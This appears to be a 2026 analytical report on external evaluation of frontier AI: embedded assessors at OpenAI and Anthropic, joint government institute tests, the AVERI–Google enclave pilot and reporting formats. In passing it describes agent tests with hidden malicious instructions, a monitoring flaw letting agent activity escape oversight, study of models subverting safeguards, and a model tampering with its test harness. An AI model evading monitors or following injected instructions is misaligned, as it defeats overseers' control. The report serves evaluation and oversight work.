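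With a levy, nobody has to be persuaded to pay. The PCAOB, for example, inspects American audit firms but gets most of its money from a mandatory fee on public companies, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep AI companies happy. Fathom helped draft the federal bill that would license evaluators, so Freedman was also defending his own proposal.

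None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access. A developer can pay its levy in full and still refuse to let its engineers talk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

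Both accounts could be true, since an employee who shows an evaluator a document without permission may have helped the evaluator and also broken the company's rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had already agreed to let the evaluators see it.

The dismissals could damage evaluations even if OpenAI was within its rights. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less in an interview. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a list of what staff may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first.

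### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The four assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo gets OpenAI's training data and records, as well as computing power for its own tests, so its two reports will probably mix records review with evaluator-run tests.

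METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities there, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

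Critics argued that this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's assessors may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless they involve OpenAI first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

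Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some vetting is normal when outsiders handle company secrets, but a developer could use it to keep out its sharpest critics. Assessors could publish how many people the developer rejected and the reasons it gave.

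Apollo's rule about conversations could have the largest effect on what it publishes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives the company a lot of control over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

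### GovAI's terms for embedded work

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* was written by a team mostly from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Its recommendations are a useful standard for comparing Anthropic's promises with OpenAI's pilot, although no developer has to follow them.

| Term | GovAI's recommendation | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
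| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar work; the developer must give a specific reason for any refusal | "Comparable to an employee's" | Selected models, data and records; approved staff |
| Duration | Continuous | "Ongoing" under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only | Sensitive information only, under Amodei's pledge | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
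| Unfavourable findings | The evaluator keeps editorial control | Protected under Amodei's pledge | OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reports | Detailed and at least quarterly | Not settled in September | Two reports |

As written, Anthropic's terms are closer to GovAI's than OpenAI's are. But Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and Accenture has such ties. An evaluator could have excellent access and still be a poor choice because of conflicts of interest, and one without conflicts could still see very little.

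Even a narrow right to redact can leave readers to take a finding on trust, so the evaluator's statement about whether a redaction was material matters most when the developer removes evidence. The GovAI team also considers letting developers block publication of everything except the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade more developers to take part, but it would let them suppress the worst results, and the team's recommendations rule it out.

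Staff rotation would give the developer different evaluators for each review, so that evaluators don't become too friendly with the people they assess. But newcomers have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of AI agents, so that much of it could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who has just arrived would be less likely to find something like that. Where there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who don't work inside the developer could review the findings periodically.

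The GovAI team suggests a cooling-off period that would cover jobs with the developer's competitors as well as the developer. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. For Faculty, the rule would also need to cover moves within Accenture, since an evaluator could otherwise transfer to the Claude sales team without changing employer.

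The agreement should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over testing within the agreed scope and preserve their whistleblower rights. Serious findings would go to a named senior employee at the developer, who would have to oversee the response. If the problem remained unresolved, the evaluator could take it to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues expect this last step to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to host evaluators.

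## Joint tests by government AI institutes: who designed and who ran them

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their embedded evaluators may see. Developers have much less control over joint tests by government institutes, because most of the tested models have had open weights, so an institute can run them on its own computers. But the institutes depend on one another, since one may write a task that another runs and a third scores. All of them put their names on the report.

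The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members from nine countries and the EU. It has published three joint exercises, and Adan and colleagues had found no later one by October 2026.

### Three exercises

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of them in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other seven members contributed "input", according to the pilot's report, which doesn't name them.

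The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main part. The institutes sent two models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators who knew the languages checked them. On average, the annotators accepted about 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's.

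The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%.

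| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Led by | Ran models | Other documented work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore | US, UK, Singapore | Unnamed members gave "input" |
| February 2025, languages | Two models, ten languages, five types of harm | Singapore, with Japan | Singapore (all languages), Japan (Japanese), Australia (Mandarin) | Institutes translated, annotated and analysed their own languages, including Kenya for Kiswahili and Canada for Cantonese and Farsi |
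| February 2025, hacking | Cybersecurity benchmarks | UK | UK | France supplied a benchmark; Japan and Korea translated; Australia, the EU and the US helped with analysis |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two agents, nine languages | Singapore | Singapore (main tests), France and Korea (variations) | Kenya and France supplied tasks; institutes annotated their own languages |
| July 2025, hacking | Two agents on 119 tasks | UK | UK, Australia, EU | Kenya, Canada and Korea helped with analysis |

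The variations show why an institute might want to run tests itself. France thought the instructions for the judge models asked an unnecessary question, so it wrote different instructions and tried them in a complete run on a model it hosted. Korea repeated the fraud and leakage tests five times at each of 11 randomness settings and found no significant difference in safety.

### Designing a test and controlling the means to run it

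Adan and colleagues asked whether African evaluators depend on others because resources are scarce in Africa or because of how institutions organise shared evaluations. The network was a useful comparison because most of its members are rich countries.

Their framework, PAAI, covers four aspects of an evaluation. Power is who controls it. Access is the terms on which an evaluator can use models and computers, such as for how long and who can end that use. Adequacy is whether the resources and methods are good enough for the purpose, including whether the test fits the place where people will use the model. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

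Joint tests involve two types of authority. Design authority is control over the tasks, the definition of harm and the scoring. An institute that contributes tasks to a test whose rules another institute wrote has limited design authority. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and access to models.

More hardware doesn't always give an institution the authority to run a study. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and ran. The study needed only one consumer graphics card, but the hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run it.

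The two types of authority give four combinations:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Doesn't control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | "Constrained independence": Lelapa AI in South Africa built and tested its own language model, though on free Microsoft credits | "Dependent innovation": the team behind AfroBench designed tests for 64 African languages but relied on credits from Google and OpenAI |
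| **Doesn't control the design** | "Execution without design": the EU AI Office in July 2025 | "Extractive collaboration": Kenya's institute in both exercises |

"Extractive" is a loaded word for the last group because it implies exploitation. Adan and colleagues put Kenya in that group even for July 2025, when Kenya had part of the design authority. By the same definitions Canada belongs there too, but Singapore does not seem to have exploited Canada.

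For the joint exercises, Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise. Ten institutes in three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the third, which leaves 29. In each record, they noted what the institute designed, whether it ran models, whether it had direct access or worked through the lead, what credit it received, and how good the evidence is.

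Seven of the 29 records have no documented role because the pilot's report names only its leads. Of the other 22, eight are for institutes that led all or part of an exercise, and all eight show the institute running models. Only five of the remaining 14 do: Australia in both later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office in July 2025. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone can't explain who ran the models.

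The evidence for the fourth combination is thin, since only the EU AI Office is documented as running tests but not as designing them. Seah and colleagues write that after some initial tests, each institute running the hacking tasks varied different settings. Adan and colleagues elsewhere count an institute's own variations as design, so the EU AI Office could count as a designer if it chose its own settings. Neither paper reports who chose the settings.

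### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

For the July 2025 joint test, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent would need. In one task, the agent has to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile network, and send a customer a fake link for changing their mobile payment PIN. Both agents refused to do this in English but did it in Telugu, a language of southern India. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced Safaricom's payment service with Airtel's equivalent.

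Kenya translated all the tasks into Kiswahili. Singapore ran them on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and sent Kenya the results with a guide for annotators and a calculator for the statistics. Kenya's staff labelled the Kiswahili results and wrote the analysis, and four of them are credited as co-authors.

Kenya had more influence over its results than "the lead ran and scored the tests" would suggest. Adan and colleagues emphasise that the scoring used instruments designed elsewhere, which is true of the annotation guide and the judge models. But Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rates from human labels, so Kenya's staff decided which Kiswahili results counted as safe, following rules written under Singapore's lead.

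In the terms used for single evaluations, Singapore's work was evaluator-run, while Kenya's was a records review of another evaluator's runs. A headline such as "Kenya tests AI agents for fraud" would suggest that Kenya ran the tests, which it is not known to have done, and would omit the tasks Kenya wrote.

### Automated scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two judge models also scored every result in July. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of results and the other on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of task. The second judge's developer says it supports only English, so some of the disagreement was predictable.

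In Kenya's own analysis, the two judge models disagreed with Kenya's annotators on about 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili results. The annotators passed only 35% of the results, so a judge that failed every result without reading it would have disagreed with them slightly less often than either model did.

Adan and colleagues argue that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over infrastructure, who were best placed to notice the problem. They accept that the records can't show that one caused the other. Kiswahili fits this argument. Telugu fits it partly, since Canada annotated it and ran no models. Hindi doesn't fit, because Singapore annotated it and had more control than any other participant.

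The February exercise doesn't fit the argument well either. The judge's verdicts differed from the human annotators' most often in Japanese (18.9%), though Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The Kiswahili result may have looked better than it was, because annotators in February could see the judge's verdicts and may have been influenced by them. In July the organisers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

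The ranking for July is also uncertain. Australia's analysis of Mandarin found disagreement of 34% to 65%, depending on the judge and type of task, which is higher than any figure in the main text for any language. Australia may have handled unclassifiable results differently, but if its figures are comparable with the others, Mandarin is among the languages with the most disagreement.

### What an institute can check without running the models

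Kenya received the agents' actions and answers in Kiswahili as well as their scores, so it could label them again, recalculate the pass rate, and look for mistranslations and broken tools.

Japan showed in February that reviewing the answers from another country's test runs can reveal a judge model's errors. Its staff read 800 answers from Singapore's runs and found 111 unacceptable, of which the judge model had caught only 52. The judge missed the other 59, more than half of the unacceptable answers, although it disagreed with the staff about acceptability in only 7% of all cases. Japan also ran its own tests, but this finding did not depend on them.

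Other questions require new runs. In July, 13 of the fraud tasks hid a malicious instruction in something the agent had to read. The larger model passed 31% of these tasks in English, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. It may have resisted the instructions in Kiswahili, or a badly translated tool may never have delivered them. The annotators may also have interpreted the rules differently. Canada's team noticed better results in Farsi than in English on similar tasks and suspected the models were too weak in Farsi to follow the hidden instructions.

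Kenya could have investigated the tool and the annotations by reading the 13 transcripts. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, so somebody would have had to run the tasks again to find out whether the result was a fluke. Kenya recommended adapting the judge models to Swahili, but there is no record that it could try a different judge in a full run, as France did.

An institute that received only the final scores could have checked much less. It could still compare the totals, which don't match. Seah and colleagues list 79 fraud tasks, but the Kiswahili results cover 77. The two missing tasks come from a group of 66 that includes Kenya's ten. Kenya would know whether it had annotated all ten of its tasks, but readers can't tell whether the organisers dropped two tasks, merged duplicates or made a mistake in the list.

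The July tests are even harder for outsiders to repeat because Seah and colleagues don't name the models. The February exercise is easier to repeat because its prompts are public and both models are named and have open weights, though the results don't show which model got which score.

Raw run data can also settle errors in a report. In their main analysis of the hacking tasks, Seah and colleagues find that Model E did worse when its answers were more random and that Model F was hardly affected. In their list of key findings, they reverse the two models. The list is probably wrong, since the detailed analysis supports the first version, but an institute with the run data could check in a few minutes.

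### Undocumented runs may still have happened

Adan and colleagues worked only from documents, so "none recorded" means that the published reports don't mention a run. A report may describe the lead's work more fully than anyone else's. Canada's record for July lists Canada's work on Farsi but not the work on Telugu that Seah and colleagues credit to Canada, so the reports could also have left out a few test runs.

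The pilot provides the weakest evidence about whether Kenya ran any tests. Kenya has no documented run there, but the pilot's report doesn't describe the work of any member that didn't lead. Any conclusion drawn from Kenya's lack of documented runs therefore rests on the other two exercises.

The documents also cannot show whether an institute wanted to run models. Canada may have agreed to contribute linguists while others contributed computers, which would be a sensible way to divide the work, and Kenya may have made the same choice. Adan and colleagues accept both possibilities and plan to interview participants about how the institutes agreed on their roles.

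Their broad definition of independence also limits the findings, because it already includes running the tests. This partly explains why the only two African projects with "high" independence controlled both their design and their infrastructure. Three of the researchers coded each case separately and then agreed on an answer, but they don't report how often they first disagreed, so readers can't tell how many codings were uncertain.

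A short contribution record, written by the institutes themselves, could have answered most of the open questions:

| What the published documents leave open | Entry that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether Kenya and Canada ran any models | A list of runs, with the institute that started each one |
| Whether they chose not to | Whether the lead offered access, and whether the institute accepted |
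| What seven members did in the pilot | One sentence from each member about its work |
| Whether the EU AI Office designed its own variations | The name of whoever chose the settings |
| What happened to two fraud tasks | A list of dropped tasks, with reasons |
| Whether Kenya could check or repeat its results | The files it received, and whether it may run the tests again |

The answers would affect what the network should do next. If Canada and Kenya turned down access because they preferred language work, the institutes may only need to describe their roles more clearly. If Kenya asked for access and didn't get it, the network has a bigger problem. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no evidence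 in public documents that it has its own computers for this work.

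## The AVERI and Google pilot: hardware evidence of what was run

Singapore's institute could run the joint tests on its own platform mainly because the models had open weights. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so in the summer of 2026 the institute joined an experiment with a different arrangement. The institute put secret test questions onto a computer in Google's cloud, Google put a Gemini model onto the same computer, and each relied on the hardware to stop the other from reading what it had supplied. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, had done the same with other questions shortly before.

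*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls this a double-blind evaluation, meaning that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. In medicine, the term usually means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. The technical report's 30 authors come from all five participating organisations, and 15 list Google as an affiliation, so most of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from its participants.

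### Why both sides have something to hide

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's API sends its questions to the developer in plain text. The developer could then train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. An agreement not to retain the data, like the one ARC Prize requires, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research as strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

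The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers are reluctant to hand over weights that are expensive to produce and that a thief could use without any safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had argued that existing methods neglected the evaluator's privacy in particular.

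### Who supplied what

| Part of AVERI's test | Who supplied it | Who was meant to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks; AVERI encrypted them | AVERI and MLCommons, but not Google |
| Model weights | Google DeepMind | Google only |
| Code that runs the model | Google | Google; AVERI could inspect only some of it |
| Code that manages the exchange | OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software | Anyone, because it is open source |
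| Computer | Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor | Nobody can read its memory during the run, if the protection works |
| Answers and grading | The model wrote the answers; AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them | AVERI only |

The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore used its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

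The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's label for it, "frontier class", is generous, because Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview to more than a year before the pilot, and Google itself described the model as the fastest and cheapest in its family. A cheap, older model was a sensible choice for a first attempt, but it meant that Google was risking one of its least valuable secrets.

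According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures and published no safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not how often the model gave dangerous answers.

Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the pilot. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts API credits from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR's policy wouldn't allow it to accept such donations from employees of companies it evaluates. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of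 its software.

### How each side checks the computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see inside it. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that inspected the memory chips would see only scrambled data.

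The evaluator also needs to know what software is running inside the enclave, because an enclave could protect a program that sends every question to Google. The evaluator can identify the software by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

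An attestation is a signed report of these hashes. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a signing key from them. Certificates from the manufacturer let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the check goes like this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before passing control to it.
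2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in its report. This stops a cheat from showing the report of a genuine enclave while directing the evaluator's questions to another machine.
3. The evaluator sends a random number, which the report must also include. Otherwise, somebody could reuse a valid report from last week.
4. The processor signs the report, and the evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
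5. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to trust, and sends its questions only if they all match. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

The graphics processor needs its own check because it does most of the model's calculations. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar system for private chats, in which the user's computer requires evidence from both processors before it sends anything.

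A matching hash is only useful if the evaluator knows what the software does. The design therefore calls for reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file. An evaluator can read the code, compile it and compare the hashes, or leave this to somebody it trusts. The lowest layers, such as the processor's own internal code, remain secret, so the evaluator has to trust the chip maker for those.

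### Approving code with parts blacked out

Trask and colleagues illustrate the next step with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. Google doesn't want to show outsiders all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Under the proposal, each side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. Google's hidden code could add and multiply numbers, for example, but couldn't open a network connection or save a file to a location whose contents later leave the enclave. An OpenMined tool checks the hidden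 code against the list and reports the result to the other side.

OpenMined's main program, PySyft, then manages the approvals. If the two sides need to make their code compatible, they can first exchange mock versions of the model or the questions. Each side then uploads its real material and reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The parties choose who receives the results. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

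The list of permitted operations protects secrets, but it doesn't ensure a fair test. A neural network is mostly addition and multiplication, so hidden code that can only add and multiply could still contain a second, more cautious model that answers the dangerous questions. The evaluator would know that its questions had stayed inside the enclave, but not that the answers came from the ordinary Gemini. Nothing suggests that Google did this. To rule it out, the evaluator or someone both sides trust would need to read the hidden code.

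### Where Google remained in the chain of trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without far more engineering than the project allowed, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew and accepted this limit, which meant the guarantee that hidden code couldn't send the questions out didn't cover all of Google's code.

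AVERI also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can make an identical copy.

In the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which was the biggest departure from the full design. Under that design, AVERI would check the chip maker's signature itself and wouldn't have to trust any central service.

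Enclaves normally protect a customer from a cloud company, which would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection and usually has little reason to. In this pilot, the cloud company, Google, was also the developer, which wasn't supposed to see the questions and might have had more reason to break it. Google supplied the model, the computer, some code that AVERI couldn't read, and the service that confirmed everything was in order.

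The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google could see them only by subverting its own security product. That is still much better protection than an API offers, since a developer can read questions sent through an API just by opening a log. Google also sells this product to other companies and would lose a lot if they found out it had cheated.

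AVERI could reduce its dependence on Google by using another company's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK institute. That version ran on Microsoft's cloud, according to MINT Research, but the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test used five rows of a public dataset. Google might be much less willing to put Gemini's real weights on a competitor's machines. Letting AVERI verify Intel's signature directly would be an easier first step.

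### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows which software an enclave had loaded when the evaluator checked it. The weights and questions arrive later, so the attestation covers them only if the approved software records their hashes and has the enclave sign the record. With that record, an evaluator could show which code ran on which inputs, and in what environment. Trask and colleagues don't mention a published hash of the Gemini weights, so a reader couldn't match the tested model to any other copy.

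A hash check can miss code loaded after the hashes are calculated. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an example in WhatsApp's system for processing private messages with AI. The enclave loaded some configuration files after it had calculated its hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to load harmful code, and the hashes would still have matched. This was one of 28 problems the firm found, eight of them serious.

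Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help stop models from tampering with their own tests. If a model altered its harness, they write, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But they say the hashes are taken as the software loads, and that an administrator who could log in might change the code afterwards. A model that broke in during a test could presumably do the same, so the enclave would have to keep checking its software throughout the run.

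Even a perfect attestation wouldn't show that customers get the tested model. Google could publish the hash of the weights in its public products, but outsiders couldn't check it unless those products ran in enclaves too. Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behaviour. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch AI tested an open-weight model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies that host it. The model scored about 80% on a science benchmark through some hosts and below 40% through others, for reasons such as cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings.

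An attestation also doesn't show that the test is any good, since an enclave will run badly written questions exactly as given. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the settings of a test. AVERI's questions may show whether the model helps someone who openly asks for a weapon, but not whether it helps someone who spreads the request over a week of innocent-looking conversations.

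Companies can also discard unfavorable runs. Trask and colleagues begin their report with a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. An enclave wouldn't have prevented this, because all 27 tests could have had valid signatures. AVERI is better protected than Chatbot Arena was, because nobody can run its secret questions without its approval, so it knows how many times they have been run. But Google could still try 27 versions on similar public questions and send AVERI the one that behaved best. To rule that out, AVERI would need to choose the version itself or be able to confirm which one customers use.

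### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents it from switching to other weights later. For each answer, the developer calculates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to benchmark scores.

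The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computing. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one pass through GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, in under 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights). At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take more than ten days, even if one pass covered a whole answer.

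An enclave needs far less extra computing. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, so a ten-hour test would take less than half an hour longer. That figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 tests, and they don't report their own measurement. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Model size is another. The pilot's model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them, and the enclave would also have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to work on that next.

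Zero-knowledge proofs also wouldn't have solved AVERI's problem on their own. South and colleagues' method keeps the developer's weights secret, but the questions are public, and the developer needs them to make the proof. It is better suited to a developer that wants to convince outsiders of its score on a public benchmark.

Homomorphic encryption could hide the questions because it lets a computer process data without decrypting it. But Help Net Security's *Google’s open-source HEIR lets AI work with data it can’t see* (2026) still describes the computation this requires as significant. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't prove which model gave the answer.

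### Who ran the test?

The grades of execution mostly assume that whoever operates the machine also controls the run. An enclave can let one party operate the machine while another controls the run. The pilot ran on Google's computers, but AVERI supplied the questions, had to approve the code and was the only party able to decrypt the answers. AVERI therefore fits the definition of an executor better than Google does, and the pilot was an evaluator-run test through access that the developer provided. However, Google's services verified the attestation, and AVERI couldn't inspect all the code.

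It would matter little if a Google engineer had started the run, because an evaluator with a valid attestation can check the software remotely. A human witness would have to trust what the engineer's screen displayed. If the enclave also encrypts the answers so that only the evaluator can read them, the developer can't pick out the embarrassing ones and change them.

But attestation can't make every test evaluator-run. If a developer runs its own questions in an enclave and publishes the signed result with no outsider involved, the result is still developer-reported, because the developer chose the questions and could have left other runs unreported. The signature makes the result harder to fake, and a later reviewer could be more confident that the records were genuine. The reviewer would still need another source to find out whether any records were missing, as METR had with the agents'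 message board in the Hugging Face case.

Enclaves might also give evaluators deeper access than they get now. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a project with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on grey-box tests of frontier models. The auditor's code would run next to the weights, and only agreed outputs would leave the enclave. The two sides would have to choose those outputs carefully, because an auditor who could export large tables of numbers could copy parts of the model.

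Google never saw the questions or the answers, so it can't check AVERI's grading. If AVERI marked a harmless chemistry answer as dangerous, Google could not find the mistake. AVERI could show Google a few of the disputed items and then retire them from the benchmark. Or it could ask a second evaluator to grade a random sample, which would keep the questions from Google but let one more organisation see them.

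## Record formats that state who executed a run

A signed report from a secure enclave can identify the software used in a test, but few evaluations run in enclaves. Readers usually depend on a written report or a database entry, for which several formats exist. These formats cover the model and the test in detail but have much less room to record who started the run, who watched it and who paid.

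### What the existing formats cover

*Audit Cards* provides a checklist for reports by any auditor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard, mainly for developers, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It comes from the same government institutes as the joint tests.

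*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a schema, a fixed set of fields for a computer-readable record, and a public database that uses it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the company's advice on what outside evaluators should report.

| Format | Main contents | Closest item to "who executed the run" |
|---|---|---|
| *Audit Cards* | Auditors' expertise, scope, method, access, conflicts of interest, review | Whether the auditors were employees or outside contractors |
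| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Model version, safeguards, elicitation, grading, number of runs | None in the summary checklist |
| Best practice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Purpose of the test, choice of benchmark, procedure, changes between runs | It addresses evaluators who run the tests themselves |
| Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues | Source, model, settings, scores and optionally every answer | A label for the evaluator's relationship to the developer |
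| OpenAI's playbook | Claim, tasks, tested system, budget, elicitation, validity checks | None |

An appendix to *Audit Cards* usefully divides an evaluation into design, execution and publication. But the checklist concerns publication, and answers to its questions about "the auditors" wouldn't show whether the auditors ran any tests. METR could have answered nearly all of those questions about its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, although it ran none of the tests.

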